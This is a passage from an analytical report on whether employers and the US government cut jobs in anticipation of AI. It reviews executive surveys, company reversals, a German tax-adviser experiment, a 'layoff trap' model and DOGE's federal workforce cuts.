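- Economic historians test whether panics destroyed banks by checking how well the banks' finances predict which of them failed. The same check would work for layoffs. If falling sales and high debts fully explain the cuts that companies blame on AI, there is nothing left for belief to explain.
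- Beliefs sometimes change suddenly. METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automation sooner, while Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*, notes that some AI executives have begun to retreat from talk of automating jobs. If these beliefs drive decisions, plans to hire or invest should change soon afterwards, even where AI can do no more than before.

To show that the decisions did harm, researchers would still have to compare the later earnings of people who lost their jobs early with those of similar people whose employers waited. They would need to do this both in occupations that AI later took over and in those it did not. If early dismissal left people worse off in both, the harm to workers would not depend on the forecast being wrong.

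## How employers act on expectations about AI

An anticipatory layoff is a job cut that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work later. When a company blames AI for cutting jobs, AI may already have taken over the work, managers may only expect it to, or they may have wanted to save money anyway. Public announcements rarely make clear which. Most of the evidence comes from executives describing their own decisions, but a few researchers have run experiments that changed what employers believed.

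### What executives report

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,006 executives for Harvard Business Review. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a Work Forward newsletter article, quotes the main results.

| What the company had done | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Made small to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
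| Made large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large job cuts because of AI it was actually using | 2% |

Altogether, 60% of respondents said their companies had cut jobs in anticipation of AI. The press release for the full report, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), puts the ratio of anticipatory cuts to cuts from AI in use at thirty to one. That ratio seems to come from dividing 60% by 2%, which compares anticipatory cuts of any size with only the large cuts from AI in use. Comparing only large cuts gives about ten to one. The figures also count companies rather than jobs, so a firm that dismissed five people may count as much as one that dismissed 5,000.

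Other surveys found far fewer cuts. Goldman Sachs asked its bankers about their clients and found that only 11% of the companies were cutting jobs because of AI, though the share was 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, October 2025). *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports that nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said AI had made no difference to employment at their own firms over the past three years.

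Wording may explain part of the conflict. An executive who laid people off hoping to use AI later could truthfully say that AI itself had not yet affected employment. Even so, 60% is probably too high for companies in general. Davenport and Srinivasan also founded the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm that helps companies get more value from AI, so they have an interest in showing that companies are handling it badly.

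Companies can also act on an expectation by leaving jobs unfilled. This spares current employees, is easier to reverse than a layoff, and fits the slower hiring that Federal Reserve researchers found. According to Work Forward, two-thirds of chief executives told the Wall Street Journal in December that they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about the economy and AI. Employers can freeze hiring without believing any forecast, because uncertainty is enough reason to wait.

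The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported cutting staff, and cuts were almost as common where the technology had brought poor returns as where it had brought good ones. If companies had cut jobs because AI was already doing the work, one would expect more cuts where returns were good. The result fits layoffs made in anticipation of what AI will do, but it fits ordinary cost-cutting just as well. Because all the companies had such technology, the survey can't show how many would have cut jobs without it.

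Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders, HR Dive reported. About four in ten had laid people off as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of those, or about 22% of everyone surveyed, admitted they had made wrong decisions about those layoffs. A quarter did not know which jobs would benefit most from AI, and nearly a third did not know which were most at risk. The admissions show that many employers acted on poor information, but leaders who laid off the wrong people may still think some layoffs were right.

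Both Gartner and Orgvue would gain if employers decided they needed more help with such decisions. The research firm Forrester also says 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*. This figure matches Orgvue's exactly, so both may come from the same survey, and it would be unwise to treat them as independent.

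Expectations of future cuts vary just as widely. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to at least some job cuts within two years, which could mean as little as one lost job. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked 1,435 German firms a more precise question in the summer of 2026, and most respondents were probably chief executives. Among those whose firms needed beginners, 63% expected AI to have no effect on hiring them over the next two years, 31% expected less hiring and 5.5% expected more. Most employers in this survey don't seem to be preparing for full automation.

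### Companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied on an AI chatbot to cut customer service costs, but in 2025 it began recruiting people for that work again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*).

Journalists often cite Ford as a similar case, but their accounts differ. Illingworth writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) that Ford let experienced engineers go, gave their quality checks to automated systems and put 350 engineers back on the work in June 2026. Bussewitz reports only that Ford said in June it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools disappointed. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) adds that this took three years and that many, but not all, of the engineers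 were former employees.

Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. But it isn't clear how many engineers lost their jobs because of that belief, so Ford is a better example of overconfidence in AI than of layoffs made in anticipation of what it could do.

Block, a financial technology company, made a much larger cut in February 2026, eliminating nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had already made many of them unnecessary, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. By his account, the layoffs were mostly a response to what AI could already do, rather than to what he expected it to do later. Outsiders could check this only if they knew how much work the remaining staff get done.

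In April 2026 Snap cited progress in AI as part of its reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs. Some employers seem to have made layoffs without a clear plan. *The AI layoff trap* (Stoller, 2026) reports that at a dinner for personnel chiefs that month, one from a Fortune 500 company said of its own layoffs, "We didn't have a lot of strategic intent."

Microsoft and Meta gave another reason for cutting jobs, saying they needed to free up cash while they spent heavily on AI, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). Companies that make such cuts are also acting on an expectation, but they expect data centres to earn a good return, and the people they lay off might do work that AI will never learn.

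Nobody knows how often companies reverse such cuts. The recruitment-testing company SHL surveyed 2,036 workers, and 19.1% of the Americans said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Applied to the whole American workforce, that share would be tens of millions of people. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only 49,135 layoffs that American employers attributed to AI in the first four months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by the many employers who never announce their reasons, so SHL's respondents may have understood the question loosely.

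HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* cites a survey by the firm Careerminds in which 35.6% of employers had refilled more than half of the jobs they cut. Reversals get more attention than successful cuts, because a company that manages well with fewer people has no reason to announce it again. Reported reversals show that employers sometimes cut jobs too early, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

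AI can also work well without leading to job losses. Illingworth reports that IBM's AI system answers 94% of queries to its personnel department, while the company is tripling its graduate hiring. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service and found that 31% had laid off front-line staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving staff wider duties. Layoffs were the less common response even though customer service is among the work most exposed to AI.

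### Layoffs, morale and productivity

*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026), an August article that Fortune republished, describes research into the effects of AI layoffs. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. They compared these with thousands of financial reports, millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, and transcripts of about 10,000 calls in which managers discussed results with investors.

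They found that:

- announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together, and some companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI
- employees wrote about AI much more negatively than about their employers in general, mostly because they feared for their jobs
- their opinion of AI fell sharply when their company announced layoffs due to AI
- companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive
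- managers talked about AI with consistent optimism, but this optimism had no significant relationship to productivity.

Ma concludes that layoffs make employees hostile to AI, and that this hostility cancels out much of the productivity gains AI would have brought. The first claim is fairly convincing, because employees' opinion of AI fell when the layoffs came. A fairer test would compare these companies with others that laid people off without mentioning AI, since any layoff hurts morale.

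The second half of the claim, that employees' hostility to AI reduces productivity, is weaker. A struggling company is likely to have low productivity, unhappy employees and a reason to cut jobs, even if none of these causes the others. AI that works badly would also annoy employees and fail to raise productivity. To show that hostility itself reduces productivity, researchers would need something that changed employees' opinions of AI without changing the company's prospects or its software.

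The finding about managers matters more for anticipatory layoffs. If optimistic managers had good information about what AI could do for their companies, those companies should have been more productive, at least eventually. They weren't, which suggests that the managers' optimism reflects their hopes. Fortune (2026) reported a similar conclusion from a survey of finance chiefs. One of the researchers called the finance chiefs' productivity gains from AI more of a wish than a fact.

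### An experiment with German tax advisers

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) ran a randomised experiment to test whether German tax advisers, who often run small firms, change their plans when their beliefs about automation change. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they emailed everyone on the official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and received 1,736 usable responses. The median firm had nine employees.

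The advisers first estimated the share of core tasks in four occupations that machines could already do. A computer then randomly assigned each adviser to one of four groups. Advisers in one group saw only their own estimates again. The other groups also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, either for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four.

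| Occupation | Experts' estimate of automatable tasks | Share of advisers who had guessed lower | Average rise in belief after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The institute gives every core task equal weight, so its figures have the same limits as exposure scores that count tasks instead of hours.

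After the advisers had given new estimates, Brüll and colleagues asked them about their plans for the next three years. The advisers who saw the experts' figures were chosen at random, so later differences between the groups should come from that information rather than from existing differences, such as who already uses AI. The results below correspond to the average change in belief among advisers who saw all four estimates.

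| Outcome | Level without the information | Effect of the change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear effect |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear effect |
| Planning further training for staff | 76% | About +5 points |
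| Planning to adopt AI | 71.2% | +9.4 points |

The advisers came to think that machines could do more of their employees' work and expected to earn more as a result, but they did not plan to employ fewer people. They expected tax clerks, whose tasks were supposedly all automatable, to bring in about 7% more revenue per hour. They planned to pass on very little of the gain as higher wages. They also became more likely to think that their firms would need new skills, such as writing instructions for AI.

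Brüll and colleagues linked firms' answers to Germany's largest database of job advertisements to check whether the firms' actions matched their plans. Between April and August 2025, changed beliefs had no detectable effect on whether a firm advertised a vacancy. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50. Normally 1.3% of firms would advertise one, so the result rules out a fall of more than about 15% in that rate, but not a rise of nearly 40%.

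The result for dismissals is less certain. Firms that struggle to find staff would be unlikely to plan on dismissing 23% of their staff, so some advisers may have misunderstood the question, which would make real effects harder to detect. Advisers who already used AI regularly did respond, but they planned slightly fewer dismissals as well as slightly less hiring.

#### Whether chief executives would react the same way

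Tax advisers had unusually good reasons to keep their staff. There were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that dismissed one too early might not find another. Official rules fix the prices of many services, so a faster firm can serve more clients without charging each of them less. The law also requires a licensed adviser for some filings. Several advisers said that clients want to talk to a person, and some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox.

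The same change in belief could lead to layoffs at a large software company whose chief executive has plenty of applicants but faces falling prices and shareholders who want quick savings. The experiment also changed beliefs only moderately. The advisers learned what machines could already do, but nobody tried to convince them that machines would soon do every job, and they raised their estimate for tax clerks by an average of 13 points.

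The experiment is good evidence that an employer can take automation more seriously without wanting fewer employees. This fits the earlier decision example, where a moderate rise in belief changes nothing if the employer stays below the threshold for acting. The experiment is much weaker evidence about executives who are already sure that full automation is coming, and no comparable experiment has tested them. Their response probably also depends on whether the company can sell the extra output.

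Other experiments show that beliefs can change behaviour in larger companies too. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave randomly chosen German firms information about productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry used it. Where the respondent had a lot of authority, firms that had raised their estimates were more likely to be using AI a year later. Adopting AI is real behaviour, but it is a much smaller step than dismissing people because of it.

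Rost and Stephany tested how the type of work, rather than beliefs about AI, affects managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra help, telling a random half that the work was standardised and the others that it required judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their willingness at about 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for work requiring judgement. These managers distinguished between kinds of work, whereas the critics' argument assumes that belief in automation makes workers in general look replaceable. However, the situation was hypothetical, and a manager under pressure to save money might make this distinction less carefully.

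### The AI layoff trap

Employers could also do harm when their beliefs about AI are correct. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model companies that all know how much AI will save them and how much their layoffs will reduce customer spending. Workers are also customers, so each layoff costs every company in the industry a little revenue. With *N* equal competitors, the company that lays off the worker bears only 1/*N* of the total loss.

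Suppose an industry has 20 competing companies. Replacing one worker with AI saves a company $40,000 a year, but the worker's lost spending reduces the industry's revenue by $60,000, split equally among the companies. The company that replaces the worker loses $3,000 in revenue, so its profit rises by $37,000, while its rivals lose $57,000 between them. The table shows how one company's profit changes if each company can replace one worker.

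| | The other 19 keep their workers | The other 19 replace a worker each |
|---|---|---|
| **The company keeps its worker** | $0 | −$57,000 |
| **The company replaces its worker** | +$37,000 | −$20,000 |

The company is $37,000 better off replacing its worker, whatever the other companies do. If all 20 therefore replace their workers, each company loses $20,000 and the workers lose their jobs. A promise not to replace workers would not help, because every company would gain by breaking it.

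Usually some jobs are harder to automate than others, so companies stop before replacing everyone. If *s* is the saving per automated job, *ℓ* is the revenue the industry loses per automated job, *N* is the number of companies and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder, each company automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. The best share for the companies as a group is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. With these figures, 20 competitors would automate nearly twice the share that is best for them as a group.

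In the model, a universal basic income would support people but would not reduce automation, because it doesn't change what a company gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits would not reduce automation either. Retraining helps, since workers who find good new jobs keep spending. Only a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that automating it causes rivals, removes the problem completely. In the example with 20 companies, that tax would be $57,000 per job.

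The trap depends on workers spending a lot on their own industry's products. The $60,000 loss would occur if, for example, a worker earning $100,000 spent 80% of it there and recovered only a quarter of the lost pay. No single industry receives close to that share. If workers spent 5% instead, the loss would be $3,750, and replacing them would be profitable even for the industry as a whole. The model therefore makes more sense for the whole consumer economy, but then company owners' spending matters too, and the basic model assumes they spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that including owners' spending reduces the problem but does not generally remove it.

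The basic model assumes that AI works, so it doesn't explain why companies lay off workers for AI that may never arrive. It shows how a correct forecast could lead companies to harm both their workers and themselves. If AI failed to arrive, companies that had cut jobs early would lose customers without getting the savings they expected from AI.

#### Copying other companies

Companies in the model would make the same choice whatever their rivals did, but real executives watch each other. Work Forward cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which half of 604 chief executives believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. These executives may feel safer making the same mistake as everyone else than being the only one who waited.

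Copying can also make weak evidence look strong. If ten companies announce AI layoffs, an eleventh may assume that ten management teams have each concluded that AI is ready. If nine of them copied the first, only one team reached that conclusion, and it may have been wrong. Dorsey's prediction that most companies would soon follow Block could encourage such copying.

Menkhoff's experiment gives some evidence that companies change what they do when they learn about their competitors, though they don't all copy them. When firms learned how common AI was in their industry, those that already used it cut their prices, and those that didn't use it became more optimistic about their business. The experiment doesn't provide evidence about layoffs.

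### Sincere belief or AI washing

The main rival explanation for layoffs that seem to anticipate AI is AI washing, which means giving AI as the reason for a decision made on other grounds. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway and others were replacing people with AI, but that he didn't know the proportions. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* estimates that 79% of "AI layoffs" have been unrelated to AI, and that many companies were moving people and money into new AI products.

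Employers have obvious reasons to blame layoffs on AI. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, quoted in Work Forward, points out that blaming AI sounds better than admitting to protecting profit margins and is politically safer than blaming tariffs. Gartner adds that the stock market rewards companies for such announcements, but Ma's data give little support to that claim. Block's share price jumped, but the average reaction to the layoffs he studied was close to zero. Executives who remember Block may still expect a reward, which could motivate them to make similar announcements.

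AI washing explains public announcements better than it explains surveys. An executive who answers a researcher's survey gains nothing on the stock market, although some may repeat the official reason out of habit. AI washing also can't explain Menkhoff's results, because the researcher created the difference in beliefs. In HCAMag's *In the new layoff era, AI is the ‘scapegoat’*, the economist Gad Levanon says that some employers dismiss people now because they expect not to need them in a few months or a year, while another adviser calls AI a convenient scapegoat. Both could be right, even about the same company. A manager who has to cut 10% of jobs because sales are falling may choose the ones AI seems likely to take over.

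The consultancy Oxford Economics has suggested measuring output per remaining worker to check whether AI is doing the work of people who were laid off, according to People Managing People. Productivity growth in the major economies has been weak and uneven, which is evidence against working AI being the reason for most of the job cuts. This test doesn't help distinguish employers who cut jobs because they sincerely expect AI to do the work from those who use AI as an excuse ("AI washing"), because neither kind of cut would raise output per worker before the AI arrived. Distinguishing them requires records from inside companies.

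| Evidence to look for | If AI already does the work | If managers sincerely expect it to | If AI is a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the layoff | Results from AI in use | A date and an estimated saving for future AI | Sales, debts or targets, with AI added for the announcement |
| Which jobs go | Those whose tasks AI now does | Those whose tasks managers expect AI to do | Those that are easiest or cheapest to cut |
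| Spending on AI for that work | Mostly before the layoff | Continues after it | Little at any time |
| What happens if the AI disappoints | Not applicable, since it works | The company refills the jobs | The company leaves them empty or moves them somewhere cheaper |

As the last row indicates, rehiring is useful evidence that a company sincerely expected AI to do the work, because a company that used AI only as a pretext would have little reason to bring people back on the same terms. Klarna's return to human staff and Siemiatkowski's admission suggest that he had sincerely expected the chatbot to do more. But Forrester expects employers to reverse half of AI layoffs quietly, by hiring offshore or at lower pay. Many companies would then end up with cheaper labour whatever they had believed, and researchers would need their earlier plans to find out whether that was the aim from the start.

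## What governments and AI companies have done in expectation of full automation

A government that dismisses officials may lose knowledge nobody else has, and the public has no other government to turn to, whereas a company that cuts staff too early can usually hire again, and its customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. The main example of government cuts is DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Donald Trump created in January 2025 to cut waste and modernise federal technology. Elon Musk led it for its first four months. The federal workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, and some critics think belief in AGI was one of the reasons.

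### The idea of a perfectly obedient staff

In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say they think DOGE was partly inspired by a picture of government in which a leader's orders pass through layers of officials who misunderstand, delay or quietly ignore them. In this view, AGI would replace those officials with software that does exactly what the leader wants. People who expect such software soon will see officials as obstacles who are about to become unnecessary, and will see little risk in dismissing them early.

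Farrell and Shalizi think this picture is wrong about what officials do, because officials must choose between conflicting aims as well as carry out orders. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians. Software can search for the best way to reach a goal, but someone must first decide how much each goal matters. Orders from the top rarely settle this, so officials decide case by case, often by bargaining with each other.

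Information also gets lost on its way up to leaders. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, so the central government took too much of the crop and more than 30 million people starved. A leader with a staff of AI agents would still depend on what those agents detected. Farrell and Shalizi expect them to do worst with rare or new cases, because developers train statistical models to do well on average. Software may assign a strange case to the usual category with high confidence, when an experienced official might realise that the rule needs rethinking.

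The claim about strange cases is a forecast about technology, and AI's original proofs in 2026 give some reason to doubt it. The point about conflicting aims is stronger, since even a perfect machine could not determine whose interests should come first. But a president who wants the software to apply his own priorities everywhere wouldn't see that as a problem. He would disagree with Farrell and Shalizi about who should run the government, and better AI would not resolve that disagreement.

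The academic paper they criticise most is *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which describes a hypothetical "single, vast, AGI system" that could complete all of a bureaucracy's tasks. But Bullock and colleagues also warn that AGI could give the state too much power to watch and control its citizens, or weaken the state until companies and other groups with AGI matter more than governments.

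### How much one remark can prove

Farrell and Shalizi's most striking evidence is a conversation from shortly after the 2024 election. One of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would damage national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to cut most of those jobs anyway. Farrell had told the story earlier in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, where he added that he was paraphrasing slightly and that the person had no formal role in DOGE.

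The remark shows that at least one person near the project reasoned this way. It doesn't show how common the reasoning was, or whether anyone who decided which staff to dismiss agreed with it. If only one in twenty people around DOGE thought like this, and Farrell had spoken to 20 of them, he would have had a 64% chance of hearing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The person also used the forecast to answer an objection to the cuts, not to explain why they were made. A belief used this way can do harm by removing a reason for caution, but it would not be the motive for the cuts.

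Farrell and Shalizi also cite writers with some influence in Washington. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, welcomed DOGE as a sign that software might "eventually eat the state". But he traced this hope to a libertarian essay he wrote in 2015, when few people expected AGI soon. Uber and Estonia's digital government had inspired it. He had also concluded that sabotaging public services tends to make government bigger. His plan would have started by improving the main services with technology, rather than with mass dismissals, so that private alternatives could gradually take over.

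Dean Ball, who later drafted most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is another of their examples. In *Where We Are Headed*, Ball (2025) predicted that managers would be able to give orders to up to millions of AI agents, which would obey without question. He added that this might make possible a "unitary executive", meaning a president with complete control over the executive branch. The passage is mainly about companies, and Ball notes the connection to presidential power without recommending it. He also strongly doubted that fully automated jobs would come in the next few years.

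Ball's essay and the paper by Bullock and colleagues both appeared in March 2025. The mass dismissals had begun in February, so neither publication can have caused them, though both may reflect ideas that people in Washington were already discussing.

### AI as an excuse

*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives a different account, in which nobody at DOGE has to believe the forecast. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes about technology, calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". A politician who wants to abolish an agency normally has to win an argument about whether it should exist. If he says that AI can do its work, people instead discuss how the AI would work. The AI only has to look plausible as a replacement until the officials have left with their knowledge. If it then fails, the government will need the technology companies to repair it.

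Hendrix's *DOGE and the United States of AI* (2025), a panel discussion that included Salvaggio, describes a public meeting in Georgia where voters complained to the congressman Rich McCormick about dismissals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He replied that much of the work of its newer employees was "duplicitous with AI", apparently meaning that AI duplicated it. He seems to have had no particular system in mind. The health department later reversed more than 700 layoffs at the CDC, including 400 at centres for environmental health and infectious disease, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025).

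Salvaggio's account raises the same problem as AI washing by employers, because DOGE's leaders might have made the same cuts without AI. In the panel discussion, Salvaggio also allows for a middle ground between sincerity and pretence, in that people increasingly mistake what AI companies promise for what AI can already do.

Some people around DOGE seem to have intended to replace federal workers with AI. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) cites an official who had been tracking Musk's team and told the Washington Post that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* (Haskins and Elliott) reports that Anthony Jancso, one of DOGE's earliest recruiters, was looking for engineers to help AI take over tasks from tens of thousands of federal workers. He advertised the project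 to about 2,000 former employees of the data company Palantir, some of whom replied with clown emojis.

The clearest statement from an official suggests that automation was a way to cope with the staff cuts, not the reason for them. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, ran a technology office at the General Services Administration (GSA). In a recorded meeting with his new team, he said that as the government shrank, many programmes would still have to exist, which was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation".

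### What happened to federal jobs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires at 22 major agencies in 2025. The agencies' combined workforce fell by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

Agencies dismissed few of these people. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel department, put all departures in 2025 at about 317,000 and involuntary ones at 24,000, according to Bloomberg News' *Federal workforce’s toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Many of the others accepted deferred resignation, which gave them several months' pay without work in return for leaving. Some of these departures were not fully voluntary, because people often resigned when they thought they might soon lose their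 jobs anyway.

Agencies also hired fewer people. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) shows that about 156,000 more people left in 2025 than in 2024, and 147,000 fewer joined. Lower hiring therefore accounted for nearly half of the change between the two years. Private employers also seem to have responded to AI mostly by hiring less.

Brookings recorded 25,747 cases in which the administration fired people and then took them back. Courts ordered about half of these reversals, so that half is weak evidence of whether agencies regretted the cuts. In about a quarter of cases, the agency acted without a court ruling or before one. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons dismissed 350 people in February 2025 and reversed the decision within 24 hours.

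Agencies also refilled 20,600 of the jobs that people had left through deferred resignation (Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM disputed the analysis and said that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced. Both figures can be correct if roughly 137,000 people left through the program.

By the middle of 2026 the government was recruiting again. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026) reports that the health department, which had laid off 10,000 people, wanted to hire 12,000. The Social Security Administration wanted more than 1,000, mostly to answer telephones. The person who told Farrell that AGI would make officials unnecessary in 2026 presumably expected software to be answering those calls by then.

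#### How much work AI took over

None of these counts includes jobs that AI took over, and the known examples are small. DOGE introduced a chatbot at the GSA, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). The GSA's workforce fell by 23% that year, but the chatbot helps staff with their work, and its introduction is not evidence that it replaced the people who left.

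The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is the best test case because a senior official linked its staffing to AI. FedScoop (2026) reports that in May 2025, after severe cuts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least some of the losses. The IRS later introduced AI agents that summarise cases and search documents. Gizmodo reports that Salesforce, which supplies the agents, told Axios they were meant to supplement the staff.

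But the IRS had also lost about 40% of its IT staff, and the GAO warned that the resulting skills gaps could limit its use of AI, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). By summer 2026 the agency had special permission to hire 8,000 people quickly. IRS officials said privately that staff shortages had put almost every part of the agency's work at risk.

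Other agencies lost technical staff too. The Biden administration had recently hired many AI specialists, as Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) explains. Many were still on probation, which made them among the easiest to dismiss. Officials who expected AI to take over the government's work within a few years would normally have kept the people who could install it. It is more likely that DOGE was in a hurry and cut whoever was easiest to cut than that officials thought AGI could install itself.

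In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), Schneier and Sanders found few examples of successful automation by DOGE and blamed the aims of the people in charge, not the technology. Software could have reviewed documents for disability claims, for example. About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on their claims, and Schneier and Sanders say DOGE's cuts could double that number.

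### Ideology, budgets and control

Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that the cuts had "many overlapping causes". In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell (2026) says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading online manifestos about technology and the end of democracy. Vought was an architect of Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the government, and had his own reasons for wanting a smaller civil service.

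Pew's figures on where the cuts fell partly fit both expected automation and political dislike as causes. If officials were acting mainly on expected automation, they should have cut office work everywhere, since AI does it better than physical work, whereas cuts driven by political dislike should vary by agency.

| Group | Change in staff during 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Agencies** | |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | −92.4% |
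| Education Department | −42.6% |
| Treasury | −23.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | −6.0% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | +36.1% |
| **Types of work** | |
| General administrative and clerical | −17.0% |
| All white-collar | −10.6% |
| All blue-collar | −6.7% |

White-collar jobs fell faster than blue-collar ones, and clerical jobs faster still, as we would expect if automation explained the cuts. But the differences between agencies are much larger, and they closely follow the president's priorities. An official who processes foreign aid grants is no easier to replace with AI than one who processes veterans' claims. The cuts to USAID and the Education Department would also by themselves increase white-collar losses relative to blue-collar ones, because both agencies employ mostly office workers.

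Saving money doesn't fully explain the cuts to the federal workforce. The government spent more in 2025 than in 2024, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. That doesn't rule out savings as a motive, because civilian salaries are a small part of federal spending and other costs can rise. The size of the cuts is better evidence. The president's May 2025 budget proposed reducing the workforce by about 6%, but it had fallen by nearly 10% by November, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. The administration was therefore aiming for more than its budget required.

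Control of the executive branch fits the evidence better. The administration has weakened job protections for civil servants and put more political appointees in agencies, and NOTUS reports that the White House still tightly controls hiring. Schneier and Sanders compare career officials to ballast, because their number and long service make it hard for a new president to change policy suddenly. If AI agents replaced them, a president could change how the whole government treats immigrants or companies by rewriting an instruction.

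Belief in AGI is also most likely to have mattered here. A president who wants obedient officials normally has to accept that mass dismissals will make the government less capable. Someone who expects AGI within two years may think they won't. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, goes further in the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, describing DOGE as an extreme vision of the power that technology and its wealthiest leaders should have. In that case, ideology and belief in AI are hard to separate.

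The evidence suggests that belief in AGI made some participants less worried about losing expertise and gave others a convenient answer to critics. Most of the cuts would probably have happened without that belief.

### Protective responses

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders who expect AI to transform work warned that it could bring "large-scale job displacement" and other risks, and said that governments, companies and individuals needed to be ready (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). This is the clearest case of people urging preparation because they expect automation. The need to prepare doesn't depend on full automation, since governments would need much better income support and retraining even if AI displaced only a fifth of workers.

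Politicians have proposed stronger measures, but mostly because of fears other than full automation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

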